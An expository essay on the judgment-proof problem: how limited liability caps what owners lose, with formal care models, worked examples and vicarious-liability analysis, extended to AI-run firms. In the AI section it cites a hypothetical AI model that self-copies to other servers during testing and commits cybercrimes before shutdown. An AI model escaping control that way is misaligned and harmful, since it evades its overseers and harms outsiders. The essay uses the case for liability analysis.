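# The Judgment-Proof Problem: How Limited Liability Caps What Owners Lose When Their Agents Cause Harm

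## Limited liability and defendants who cannot pay

A party is judgment proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it owes, meaning the money a court orders it to pay another party for harm. Suppose that someone who owns $30,000 causes an accident and a court awards the victim $100,000. The injurer loses $30,000, and the victim goes without the other $70,000. Shavell (1986) used these figures in *The Judgment Proof Problem* to argue that, when deciding how much care to take to avoid the accident, the injurer will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $1,000, but the injurer's expected penalty is only $300.

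Some lawyers call defendants "judgment proof" only if they own nothing. Shavell, who taught at Harvard Law School, applied the term to anyone who cannot pay the full amount they owe. This wider sense is more useful because it includes large companies. A firm with $1 billion in assets is judgment proof against a harm of $10 billion. Shavell noted that spoiled food, a drug with side effects, an oil spill or a release of radioactive material could exhaust the assets of even a very large company.

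The subject belongs to law and economics, the study of how legal rules affect behavior. Making injurers pay compensates victims and also gives people a reason to prevent harm. Economists distinguish two decisions involved in prevention. Care is whatever a party spends or does to make harm less likely or smaller. The activity level is whether, and how much, the party engages in the risky activity. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a motorist's speed is a matter of care, while the decision to drive is a matter of activity level.

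Two rules decide when the injurer has to pay. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Under the negligence rule, which governs most accidents, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law required. Under either rule, the threat of liability is limited to the injurer's assets at stake, meaning the most it can lose if harm occurs. Shavell (1986) gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose at most $100 million, it may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety. In formal models, the underspending on safety is less severe under the negligence rule than under strict liability.

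### Two sources of a cap

Some injurers have too little wealth to pay damages, and others have plenty that the law stops a court from reaching. Occasionally a statute does this by capping liability at a fixed amount. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, a 2005 working paper by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, cites the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which at that time capped an onshore facility's liability at $350 million.

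Almost every company has limited liability, which means its shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985), a standard defence of the rule, gives the example of a person who pays $100 for stock and risks only that $100. The rule matters most when the owner is rich. Shavell's injurer with $30,000 has nothing more to give, but a parent corporation worth billions may own every share in a subsidiary worth $10 million, and the subsidiary's victims ordinarily have no claim on the parent.

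Write V for the value of the company and D for the damages it owes. If the company has no other debts, the shareholders' position after the harm is

max(V − D, 0),

which means V − D when the company can pay and zero when it cannot. Their loss is therefore D or V, whichever is smaller. Victims collect that same amount and bear whatever is left of D. For a company worth $10 million:

| Damages owed (D) | Shareholders keep | Victims receive | Victims go without |
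|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $6 million | $4 million | nothing |
| $10 million | nothing | $10 million | nothing |
| $100 million | nothing | $10 million | $90 million |
| $1 billion | nothing | $10 million | $990 million |

The shareholders lose the same amount in each of the last three rows, so any money they spend to turn a billion-dollar accident into a hundred-million-dollar one brings them no return.

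Victims often do worse than the table suggests, because owners can partly choose V. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out that in an American bankruptcy, victims of a tort (a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue) are paid after lenders who hold security over the company's assets, and share what remains with its ordinary unsecured creditors. If a secured lender financed $8 million of the $10 million company, the shareholders can lose at most $2 million, and a $5 million judgment leaves the victims at least $3 million short. Owners can also dissolve the company and take the money out. State law commonly lets claimants pursue former shareholders for three to five years after that, up to the amount they received, but harm from a toxic product may take far longer to appear.

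Two doctrines sometimes let victims collect from others when a defendant cannot pay in full. Vicarious liability makes an employer or other principal liable for harm done by those who act for it, but it does not ordinarily extend to a firm's shareholders. In veil piercing, a court makes shareholders or a parent company pay a company's debts, but courts seldom do this. Easterbrook and Fischel compared it to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled", though they went on to argue that the decisions make rough economic sense. Shavell thought both doctrines could reduce risk to the extent that the additional defendant has assets of its own and can control what the injurer does.

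A cap on what an injurer can pay is a different problem from injurers escaping liability because nobody catches them or the victim never sues. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separated the two because earlier writers had treated them as interchangeable. An injurer who can pay in full but is sued after only three accidents in ten pays an average of $30,000 for a harm of $100,000, the same as Shavell's injurer with $30,000. If the harm doubles, the first injurer's average payment rises to $60,000, while the second still pays $30,000. Courts can correct for the escapes by multiplying damages in the cases that come to trial, but they cannot collect more than the defendant owns. The cap is therefore the more troublesome problem for catastrophes, because the penalty stays fixed as the harm grows.

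### Why shareholders have limited liability

The usual argument for limited liability starts with raising money. A large company needs more capital than its managers have, and it gets the money from many people who take no part in running it. Henry Manne, an American law professor, argued in 1967 that the modern public company, with its many small shareholders, could not exist without limited liability, because each share would put everything its holder owned at risk and a wealthy person would hesitate to buy even a few hundred dollars' worth.

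Diversification also depends on limited liability. An investor who spreads savings over fifty companies can absorb the failure of one. If shareholders owed company debts, each additional holding would be another way to lose everything, so prudent investors would invest in few companies and bear risks that diversification could have removed. Easterbrook and Fischel added that managers would then turn down worthwhile but uncertain projects on their investors' behalf.

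Shareholders who can lose only their stake also have less need to supervise managers, and no need to supervise one another. If each were liable for the company's whole debt, they would all care how rich the others were, because the poorer some shareholders were, the more the rest would have to pay. The same share would also be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, which would make it hard to run a stock market with a single price. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that much of this difficulty disappears if each shareholder owes only a proportionate part of the unpaid damages, and they used this to argue for abolishing limited liability in tort.

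None of these arguments shows that limited liability eliminates losses. Easterbrook and Fischel said explicitly that it moves part of the risk of failure from shareholders to creditors, and their defence of it depends on what creditors can do about that risk.

### Creditors who agreed and creditors who did not

A bank that lends to a risky company can charge for the risk. Because the bank could buy government bonds instead, the company must offer an interest rate high enough to make up for the chance of default. The bank can also write terms into the loan that restrict how the company uses the money. Lenders to small companies commonly ask the owners for personal guarantees, which remove limited liability for that debt. Easterbrook and Fischel extended this reasoning to employees, suppliers and customers, all of whom they called voluntary creditors. Voluntary creditors receive compensation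 in advance through the interest rate, wage or price, so a company that wants to take more risk must pay more. The argument is strong where the risks are known.

An involuntary creditor is someone to whom a company owes money because it harmed them, and who never agreed to deal with it. Unlike a lender, a pedestrian hit by a delivery van or a family living downwind of a chemical plant had no chance to charge interest for the risk. Easterbrook and Fischel conceded that nobody compensates these people for the risk they bear. Customers fall somewhere in between. As Shavell explained in a 2005 survey, buyers who know how dangerous a product is will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer, but buyers who underestimate the danger put too little pressure on the seller and buy too much.

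Easterbrook and Fischel answered that firms have reasons to buy liability insurance for more than they are worth. The insurer then acts somewhat like a voluntary creditor, charging for the risk and perhaps requiring precautions. This helps only to the extent that firms buy such insurance, and the judgment-proof problem weakens their motive to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Shavell showed that even someone who dislikes risk may sensibly decline such a policy, and that someone indifferent to risk always will. Firms do buy liability insurance in practice, so his result describes an incentive not to insure rather than a prediction that nobody will.

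Hansmann and Kraakman addressed another objection, that tort claims had bankrupted few publicly traded companies. They replied that a count of bankruptcies misses many shortfalls in compensation. In a hypothetical example, a company with net assets of $3 billion causes $10 billion of damage. Its victims might well settle for $2.5 billion, since $3 billion is the most they could win and a trial is slow and uncertain. The company would avoid bankruptcy, and the victims would absorb the other $7.5 billion. There were real examples in the asbestos industry, where eleven major companies had gone bankrupt since 1982. The reorganisation of one of them, Johns-Manville, put $1.7 billion, the bulk of the firm's value, into a trust for asbestos claimants. By 1991 the trust had spent its endowment settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the estimated value of the rest was $6 billion.

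Victims do not always bear the whole shortfall. Some have their own insurance, such as drivers' cover against uninsured motorists, and public programmes pay part of the cost. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* (2026) counted government among those who pay, and added that limited liability handicaps businesses with enough capital and insurance to meet their obligations, because they must compete with others that lack them.

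### Where the idea came from

Guido Calabresi contributed the first piece of the theory in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he remarked that people whose assets fall short of the harm they might do have less reason to insure against it. Shavell credited Calabresi with this point and J. S. Summers with a formal analysis of the effect on care, which the University of Pennsylvania Law Review published as *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). Summers assumed that injurers were indifferent to risk and could not buy insurance. Shavell had written an early version of his own paper before Summers's came out. The final version, published in 1986, put liability and insurance into one model and separated the decision to engage in an activity from the decision about how carefully to do it.

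In defending limited liability, Easterbrook and Fischel cited a draft of Shavell's paper for the point that any person or firm with too few assets to cover its expected liabilities is tempted to run excessive risks, so abolishing limited liability would not remove the temptation. Hansmann and Kraakman, who favoured abolition, agreed that shareholders' losses would still be capped at the point of personal bankruptcy. Abolition would therefore change little for a shareholder with few other assets, but it could greatly increase what a wealthy parent company stands to lose.

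Shavell's utility had $100 million to lose, but an AI-run firm, a company in which AI agents make most operating decisions with few or no human employees, might need very little capital. V could then be small even if the firm's agents could do large harm to outsiders. How far would limited liability let its owners treat a catastrophe as a small, capped private loss?

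## Models of how much care an owner takes

An owner whose losses are capped still has some reason to prevent accidents, because each one could cost the capped amount. The owner's level of care depends on the size of the cap, what the care achieves and where the money for that care comes from. The standard model comes from Shavell's 1986 paper, and later economists changed its assumptions to test whether such an owner always takes too little care.

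### Shavell's model

Shavell considered an injurer who alone can affect the chance of an accident. The injurer chooses a level of care x, measured by what it costs. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each additional unit reduces it by less than the unit before. An accident causes harm of fixed size L. The injurer has assets y, which are smaller than L, and for the moment has no liability insurance. If the injurer is a company with limited liability, y is what its shareholders lose when it fails.

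Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care makes

x + p(x)L

as small as possible. Shavell called this the efficient level of care and wrote it x*. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce the expected harm by exactly one dollar.

Under strict liability, each accident costs the injurer y. An injurer who is indifferent to risk, and so judges a gamble only by its average result, minimises

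x + p(x)y.

The injurer's expected cost depends on its assets, y, instead of the full loss, L. Because y is smaller than L, reducing the probability of an accident is worth less to the injurer than to society, so the injurer spends too little on care. Under Shavell's Proposition 1, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, because even the first dollar of care saves it less than a dollar. Above some level of assets, it takes some care, and the amount rises with its assets.

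The rest of the proposition deals with the negligence rule, under which Shavell assumed that courts require the efficient level of care, x*. An injurer who takes that much care owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is x*. An injurer who takes less care faces the same costs as under strict liability. The injurer compares x* with the smallest possible value of x + p(x)y and chooses the cheaper option. If y is less than x*, taking less care is always cheaper, since an injurer who takes no care can lose only y. The cost of taking less care rises with the injurer's assets while the cost of meeting the standard stays the same, so injurers with assets above a certain level take full care.

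Shavell proved that under negligence, owners switch to proper care while their assets y are still below the loss L. Over some range of assets, therefore, negligence produces proper care and strict liability does not. He explained that taking proper care removes liability entirely under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

### A worked example

Suppose, in an invented example, that a company has a 10% chance of causing an accident if its owner takes no care, and that each additional $1 million spent on care reduces the remaining chance by about 18%. With all amounts below in millions of dollars, the chance of an accident after spending x on care is p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/5). The accident would do $1 billion of harm, so the harm L is 1,000. The owner is indifferent to risk, and spending on care does not reduce the assets that victims can collect.

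Efficient spending on care is about 15 million, which lowers the chance of an accident to 0.5%. The expected harm is then 5 million, and the total cost to society is about 20 million. An owner with 1,000 million to lose would choose this level on its own. An owner with 100 million to lose spends only about 3.5 million and leaves the chance of an accident at 5%, ten times the efficient figure. The expected harm is then 50 million, of which the owner expects to pay 5 million. An owner with less than 50 million to lose spends nothing, because the first million spent on care lowers the chance of an accident by about two percentage points, which saves the owner less than a million in expected losses.

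| Owner's assets at stake (y) | Care under strict liability | Chance of an accident under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 5% | 3.5 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 2.5% | 6.9 |
| 300 | 9.0 | 1.7% | 9.0 |
| 400 | 10.4 | 1.25% | 15.0 |
| 500 | 11.5 | 1% | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.5% | 15.0 |

The negligence rule makes no difference to the owner with 100. Meeting the legal standard would cost 15, while the cheapest level of care below the standard costs 8.5 in total, with 3.5 for care and 5 in expected damages. The two costs are equal for an owner with about 368 to lose, and owners with at least that much take full care.

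If the harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000, efficient care rises to about 26.5, which would lower the chance of an accident to 0.05%. The owner with 100 still spends 3.5 and still leaves a 5% chance of an accident. Expected harm rises from 50 to 500, but the owner's expected payment is still 5. A negligence rule also helps less than before, because the standard is more expensive to meet and only owners with at least 3,680 to lose take full care.

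In both cases the owner needs assets of about 37% of the harm before a negligence rule works. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, reached the same fraction with different formulas for the cost and effect of care. The fraction depends on the formulas, but they proved more generally that courts can get more care from a poor injurer by setting a lower standard. The owner with 100 in assets will not spend 15 on care to avoid an expected cost of 8.5. If the court set the standard just under 8.5, the owner would meet it, and the chance of an accident would fall from 5% to about 1.8%.

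Ganuza and Gomez recognised that their lenient standard for poor injurers works only if injurers cannot choose how much they own. Otherwise it rewards anyone who runs a dangerous activity through a company with few assets. They thought the rule suited everyday activities of individuals, such as cycling and gardening. It would most obviously fail for limited companies, because their owners decide how much money to put in.

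The advantage of negligence also depends on courts knowing what efficient care is. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, studied injurers who may be insolvent and a legal standard of care that may be too high or too low. They favoured proportional liability, under which damages equal the harm multiplied by the probability that the injurer's negligence caused it. In their analysis, this rule did better than existing rules based on negligence, and better than strict liability as long as the standard was not too low. Courts would have little experience to guide them in setting the standard for a new technology.

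### Whether to act, and which risk to run

The cap also affects whether the owner takes on the activity at all. With 100 to lose under strict liability, the owner expects to pay 8.5 in total, so any project that brings in more than 8.5 looks worth doing. At the level of care the owner would choose, the project costs society 53.5. If the project is worth 10, the owner gains 1.5 and the victims bear 45 in uncompensated expected harm. A project worth 30 would benefit society if the owner took efficient care, since it would then cost 20, but with the care the owner would actually take, it leaves society 23.5 worse off.

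Forcing the owner to take care does not fully correct this. If a regulator made the owner spend the efficient 15 on care, the owner would expect to pay 15.5 in total and would still go ahead with a project worth 17, although it costs society 20. Shavell made the same objection to safety regulation in general, which makes injurers follow the rules but does not charge them for the expected harm that remains. Negligence has this weakness even when the injurer is rich, because a careful injurer pays for none of the harm. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, argued that firms that would file for bankruptcy as soon as a major accident occurred were unlikely to choose the right scale or the right level of care.

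A rich owner can limit its liability to that of a poor owner by running the activity through a subsidiary. Suppose a parent company has 5,000 and would pay for the harm of 1,000 in full if it ran the activity itself. Its expected cost, including care, would be 20. If it instead uses a subsidiary with assets of 100, and no court pierces the veil, its expected cost falls to 8.5. The parent gains 11.5, while society's expected cost rises by 33.5.

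Owners also choose among risks. Suppose a company with assets of 100 can do the same business in two ways that are equally profitable apart from accidents.

| Way of doing business | Chance of an accident | Harm | Owner's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| More frequent, smaller accident | 5% | 500 | 5 | 25 |

Either accident would wipe out the company, so the owner cares only about how often an accident happens. The owner therefore prefers the rare catastrophe and would pay up to 4 to choose it, although its expected harm to society is four times as great. An owner with 10,000 to lose would expect to lose 100 from the rare catastrophe and 25 from the more frequent accident, and so would choose the more frequent accident, which is also better for society.

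Most activities carry a range of possible harms. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, capped each harm at the most the injurer can pay, then took the average. Suppose that 99 accidents out of 100 each cause harm of 10 and the hundredth causes harm of 10,000. The average harm is about 110, but the average cost to an owner with 100 to lose is about 11. The owner would pay in full for every ordinary accident while leaving about nine-tenths of the expected harm out of its decisions.

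### When money for care comes out of the same assets

Shavell assumed that care does not reduce the assets available for damages, mainly to keep the model simple. This assumption suits care that consists of effort, such as paying attention while driving, but companies usually have to buy care. If a company spends $1 million on safety equipment and an accident then bankrupts it, the owner is no worse off for having bought the equipment, because victims would have taken the million anyway. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) showed that under strict liability, injurers who pay for care and might go bankrupt may take either too little or too much of it, and that richer injurers do not necessarily take more.

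Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, set out a simpler version of the argument. After spending x on care, the owner has y − x left to lose, and so minimises

x + p(x)(y − x).

An extra dollar of care costs the owner only 1 − p(x) dollars, because with probability p(x) that dollar would have gone to victims anyway. Miceli and Segerson described the difference as a subsidy to care. But spending on care also leaves the owner with less to protect, which weakens its incentive to take care. Miceli and Segerson found that owners with few assets take too little care, and that care rises with assets until it passes the efficient level, then drops back to that level once the owner is rich enough to prefer paying damages in full.

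The subsidy is only as large as the probability of the accident, so in the worked example the owner with 100 in assets raises its spending only from 3.47 to 3.54. The company takes excessive care only if it has between about 1,010 and 1,015 in assets, and it then spends at most $25,000 more than the efficient $15 million. The effect is larger for common, small accidents. If the chance of an accident without care were 80% and the harm only 20, efficient care would be 5.8, and a company with assets of 26 would spend about 6.8.

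For this reason, Trout (2025) concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of insurance for AI developers, that the subsidy would not offset the judgment-proof problem for low-probability catastrophic risks. A company facing a 1% chance of catastrophe gets a 1% subsidy on its safety spending, and the subsidy shrinks further as the company makes the catastrophe less likely.

Economists disagree about which liability rule leads to better care when care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded that strict liability then produces more care than negligence, both for a risk-averse person and for a corporation. Miceli and Segerson found that negligence still leads to efficient care over a wider range of assets. In the example, their model predicts full care from assets of about 378 under negligence and about 1,010 under strict liability. A company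 with assets of 100 takes the same inadequate care under both rules in their model, so the choice of rule matters little if the harm is many times larger than the company's assets.

Miceli and Segerson also added the cost of going to court. If the injurer's assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, victims have no reason to sue, and the injurer takes no care. An injurer with slightly more may spend just enough on care to bring its assets down to the level where suing is not worthwhile. If a trial costs each side 2 in the example, a company with assets of 4 or less would face no lawsuits. A company with between 4 and about 4.4 would spend the excess on care. A company with more than that would find it cheaper to accept a 10% chance of losing everything.

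In *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, Friehe and Tabbach let injurers choose both kinds of care at once. They found that spending on monetary care may exceed the efficient level under either liability rule, and that giving a potentially judgment-proof injurer more assets may increase the total cost to society. These results qualify the idea that more capital always means more safety, but they do not show how often or by how much care is excessive.

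### Care that limits the damage

In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely but does not reduce the harm it causes. Many precautions instead reduce the harm without making an accident less likely, as a lifeboat greatly reduces the number of deaths when a ship sinks. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest modeled this case in their 2003 paper by fixing the probability of an accident at p and letting care reduce the harm, written h(x).

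Because an owner gains nothing by limiting a harm that will bankrupt the company anyway, it does one of two things. It takes efficient care and stays able to pay, or it takes no care at all. A careful owner pays x* + p·h(x*) on average, and a careless one pays p·y. The owner therefore chooses care only if

y ≥ h(x*) + x*/p.

Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening whatever the owner does. It would cause 10,000 in harm if the owner took no care, and every 3.5 spent on care halves the harm. Efficient care is again about 15, which reduces the harm to about 500. By the formula, the owner takes this care only if it has at least about 2,000 to lose. An owner with 1,000 could pay for the smaller harm twice over, but it spends nothing on care, so an accident would cause the full 10,000 in harm. Taking no care costs it an average of 10, which is 1% of its assets, while efficient care would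 cost it 20, made up of 15 for the care and an average of 5 in liability.

The probability is in the denominator of the last term, so the rarer the accident, the more an owner must have at stake before it takes any care. If the accident were ten times rarer and ten times larger, the expected harm and the efficient level of care would not change, but the owner would need about 20,000 to lose before it took any care. A negligence rule lowers the threshold to x*/p, which is about 1,500 in the original case and 15,000 in the rarer one.

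Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, found that owners do not take excessive care when precaution reduces only the size of the harm, even if the money for it comes out of the company's own assets. In their example, an owner has 100 to lose and faces a 10% chance of an accident. If less care raises the harm from 120 to 240, society's expected loss doubles from 12 to 24, but the owner's stays at 10, so the owner has no reason to limit the harm. If less care instead raises the probability from 10% to 20% while the harm stays at 120, society's expected loss again doubles, but the owner's also doubles, from 10 to 20, which gives the owner some reason to prevent accidents.

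When an owner can buy both kinds of precaution separately, it may buy too little of the kind that reduces the harm from an accident and too much of the kind that makes an accident less likely. Suppose that a ship's owner has 200 to lose. A shipwreck would do a harm of 1,000, or 100 if the ship carried lifeboats costing 5. Navigation equipment reduces the chance of a wreck as care did in the worked example. The efficient choice is to buy the lifeboats and spend about 3.5 on navigation, for a total expected cost of 13.5. With lifeboats, the owner could pay the damages in full, but it does better without them. A wreck would then cost it all of its 200, so it spends 6.9 on navigation, twice the efficient amount, and would seem unusually careful to an observer who looked only at the navigation equipment. Its own expected cost falls to 11.9, while society's rises to 31.9.

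Some precautions, such as driving more slowly, reduce both the chance and the size of an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found that owners can take excessive care of this kind only if the last dollar they spend on it saves less than a dollar of harm when an accident happens. They also expected real accidents to mix these cases, so an owner's choices would be less sharp than in the formulas.

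### Risk aversion

Shavell's proposition holds for both risk-averse and risk-neutral injurers, but Shavell compared only injurers whose assets are less than the harm. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, also considered injurers who can pay in full. He showed that under strict liability, some risk-averse injurers who cannot pay in full spend more on care than some who can.

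A risk-averse person who owns 1,000 and might cause a harm of 1,000 stands to lose everything, and Shavell noted that such a person would presumably take more than efficient care. Someone with 100,000 would lose 1% of their wealth in the same accident and has little reason to go beyond the efficient level. A person with 990 is technically judgment proof but faces almost the same loss as the person with 1,000, and may well be more careful than the person with 100,000.

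The effect of risk aversion on care depends on who owns the company. A founder with nearly all their savings in one company may be very anxious to keep it. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies have much less reason to worry about losing one, and economists usually treat firms as indifferent to risk. Risk aversion makes losing the company more painful for the founder, but once the harm, L, exceeds the company's assets, y, its size no longer affects the founder's decision. If y is at most 1,000, the founder has no more reason to fear a harm of 10,000 than a harm of 1,000.

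### Future profits

Insolvency can cost owners the company's future profits as well as its present assets. In 2017, Evans and Gilpatric built a model around this motive to avoid insolvency. As Trout described it, a firm can fail either because its business earns too little or because an accident leaves it with damages it cannot pay. If the danger comes mainly from accidents, the firm may take more than efficient care. If it comes mainly from poor profits, the firm takes even less care than the ordinary judgment-proof model predicts, because spending on safety makes failure more likely.

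Suppose the company in the worked example has assets of 100 and future profits worth another 400 to the owner, who would lose both in insolvency. With 500 to lose, the owner spends 11.5 on care instead of 3.5, and the chance of an accident falls from 5% to 1%. If the future profits were worth 900, the owner would take efficient care. If they were worth more, and the company could not borrow against them to pay the damages, the owner would take too much care. This effect is much stronger than that of Beard's subsidy, and it does not fade when accidents are rare.

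But it has the same limit as any other increase in y. If the harm is 10,000, efficient care is 26.5, but the owner with 500 to lose still spends only 11.5. A listed company's share price already includes the profits that investors expect, so an estimate of y based only on the company's accounts may understate what its shareholders have to lose.

A shortage of cash can reverse the effect, because an owner with future profits to protect wants to avoid running out of money as well as causing accidents. Suppose the same company is close to running out of money, and each additional million spent on safety raises the chance of this by one percentage point. Failure would cost the owner 500 million, so each million spent on care also adds an expected loss of 5 million. The owner cuts its spending on care to about 2.6 million, less than the 3.5 million it would have spent with no future profits to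 protect.

Trout pointed out that Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, where safety spending protects outsiders and does nothing for sales. But a safer product may attract customers, so spending on safety may help the company survive. Evans and Gilpatric's main results also assume that profits cluster around one typical value. A firm that stakes everything on one new product, which will either succeed or fail, does not fit that assumption, and its level of care may go up and down as its assets grow.

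### Catastrophes caused by AI

AI systems can cause both ordinary accidents and catastrophes, and owners have different reasons to prevent them. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, separated accidents that harm a firm's customers from accidents that harm outsiders. Even without liability, informed customers can push a seller to take care by paying less for a riskier product, but outsiders cannot. Trout's example of a catastrophe for outsiders was a hypothetical AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

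The damage in that example depends partly on whether the model gets out and how long it runs before someone stops it. Testing a model before giving it internet access makes the accident less likely. Monitoring its activity, keeping a reliable way to shut it down and limiting the money or computing power it can use would reduce the damage. If the likely damage is already more than the company can pay, the owner has no financial reason to buy a measure that only reduces the damage. Limited liability therefore weakens the motive to limit the damage from an accident more than the motive to prevent one.

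Many AI safeguards, such as limiting what an AI agent can do, make an accident both less likely and smaller. An owner whose loss is capped would still pay for some of these safeguards because they lower the chance of losing the company. The owner is unlikely to overspend on them. If spending another $1 million on care would cut a $1 billion harm by 1%, it would save $10 million whenever an accident happens, which is ten times the limit in Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's condition for excessive care.

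The survival motive is the main reason to expect more care from some AI firms. A company with a valuable business may have far more to lose than the assets in its accounts, but an AI-run firm might have very little to lose. If the owner could set up an identical company the following week and move the same agents into it, insolvency would mean little more than some fees, a delay and the loss of whatever money was in the firm's account. With 5 to lose, the owner in the worked example would spend nothing on care, whether the possible harm was 1,000 or 10,000. Contracts, licences or a reputation that a replacement company could not take over would raise the amount the owner could lose, but it would have to reach 50 before the owner spent anything on care.

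## Models of how tightly an owner controls agents

In Shavell's model, the person who pays for care also takes it. Most companies instead delegate dangerous work to a driver, a plant operator or a computer program, and the owner can make an accident less likely only by influencing what that driver, operator or program does. Economists call the party who delegates the "principal" and the party who acts the "agent", and they use these words more loosely than lawyers do. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes 1984) applies them to employers and employees, firms and their independent contractors, and corporations and their managers. When a company delegates to an employee, the employee usually cannot pay for the harm an accident causes, and sometimes the company cannot either.

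### Why liability moves to the employer

Suppose a driver who owns $30,000 has a 1% chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm. If the law made only the driver liable, he would treat the harm as a loss of $30,000 and take too little care. His employer would have little reason to press him to be more careful, because it would pay for the risk only through the slightly higher wage that drivers would want for bearing it. Sykes calculated the joint gain to driver and employer as the part of the judgment that the driver cannot pay, multiplied by the chance of the judgment. Here the gain is $4,700 a year, which they can split through the wage. An employer could therefore profit from hiring people who own very little.

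Vicarious liability removes this gain. The victim can sue the driver, the employer or both, and collect the $500,000 from whichever of them has it. The employer then has a reason to screen and train drivers, watch them and punish carelessness. In *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, Kornhauser (1982) used an early model to argue that enterprise liability produces greater care in the private sector than individual liability.

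If the driver could pay in full, it would matter much less whom the law made liable. The driver and the employer could agree in the employment contract that one would reimburse the other, and so divide the risk the same way under either rule, unless bargaining or enforcement cost too much. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reviewed this literature and found agreement that the case for vicarious liability strengthens as the gap between the agent's assets and the possible harm widens. He also listed more practical advantages. Employers may know more about the dangers than their workers do, and they can reorganise the work. A victim may be unable to tell which employee caused the harm, but the firm can often find out. Even an employer that cannot influence its workers will scale back a dangerous business if it has to pay for the accidents.

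However, the rule generally does not make an employer liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, whose physical conduct the employer has no right to control. The law makes exceptions, such as for inherently dangerous work. Outside those exceptions, a company can recover the $4,700 by giving a risky job to a contractor with few assets.

### What the employer can do about carelessness

How well an employer can control an agent depends on what the employer can observe. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which a careless employee has a 4% chance of causing $500,000 in harm. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in money or effort and cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces expected harm by $15,000. The employer is liable for all the harm and would like the employee to take care, but it learns only whether an accident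 happened.

After an accident, the employer can at most withhold the year's pay. To attract a careful worker, it must offer $32,323, paid only if there is no accident, which leaves the worker with $30,000 on average after the cost of care. But a worker who skips the care still collects the pay 96% of the time and averages $31,030. So the worker is careless, even though the employer faces the full $500,000. Wages and expected damages cost the employer $50,000 a year, compared with $37,000 if it could get the worker to take care.

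Care lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so an employee will spend $2,000 on it only if an accident would cost him at least $66,667. The better the employer can observe carelessness, the smaller the penalty it needs. If it could see every lapse, a threat to withhold slightly more than $2,000 would be enough. If spot checks caught carelessness one time in ten, the penalty would have to be about $20,000, which is still less than a year's pay. Sykes explained that a penalty that depends on an accident has to be large enough to make up for all the careless acts that do no harm, while a penalty for the carelessness itself does not.

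Sykes pointed out that an employer can also threaten penalties that a court cannot. A court cannot award more than the victim lost, but an employer can dismiss someone over a small accident, which encourages care that prevents large ones. Bankruptcy can free an employee from a court judgment and protect later earnings, but it does not restore a lost job. Dismissal hurts most when the job is much better than the next one available, as it is for someone whose skills only one employer needs or whose pay rises steeply with seniority. It hurts very little if the employee can quickly find an equal job.

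Vicarious liability could conceivably make employees less careful, because it raises the cost of employing them. Wages may then fall, and workers with lower wages have less to lose. Kornhauser argued against this, reasoning that an employer who could cut wages after the rule changed would have cut them before the change. Sykes replied that this held only if workers had no bargaining power and the supply of labour was unlimited at the going wage, though he still expected the effect on care to be small.

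### Higher wages, fines and prison

Polinsky and Shavell doubted that the employees of large companies could ever pay for the harm they might do. A supertanker captain, for example, can cause an oil spill costing hundreds of millions of dollars but owns a tiny fraction of that. Even chief executives seldom have enough. Employees may also hope to hide their part in an accident or share the blame with a team, so a penalty would have to be even larger to make up for the times when nobody is penalized.

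An employer can give its workers more to lose by paying them more. Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, gives the example of a nuclear plant operator whose market wage is $50,000. The company might pay $70,000, because an operator who fears losing a $70,000 job will be more careful, and the reduction in expected liability may exceed the extra $20,000. The best wage for society might be $120,000. Extra pay is an expense to the company but only a transfer for society as a whole, so the company pays less than would be best for society.

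In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an employer that relies on pay alone to make an employee careful must offer a wage of $66,667, which raises its average wage bill by $36,000. The higher wage is worthwhile for the employer only if its liability for an accident exceeds $1.2 million. For society, care costs only $2,000 and is worthwhile whenever the harm exceeds $66,667. When the harm is between $66,667 and $1.2 million, the employee is therefore careless even if the employer pays all the damages. A company with only $1 million to lose would never offer the higher wage, even if the harm were $1 billion.

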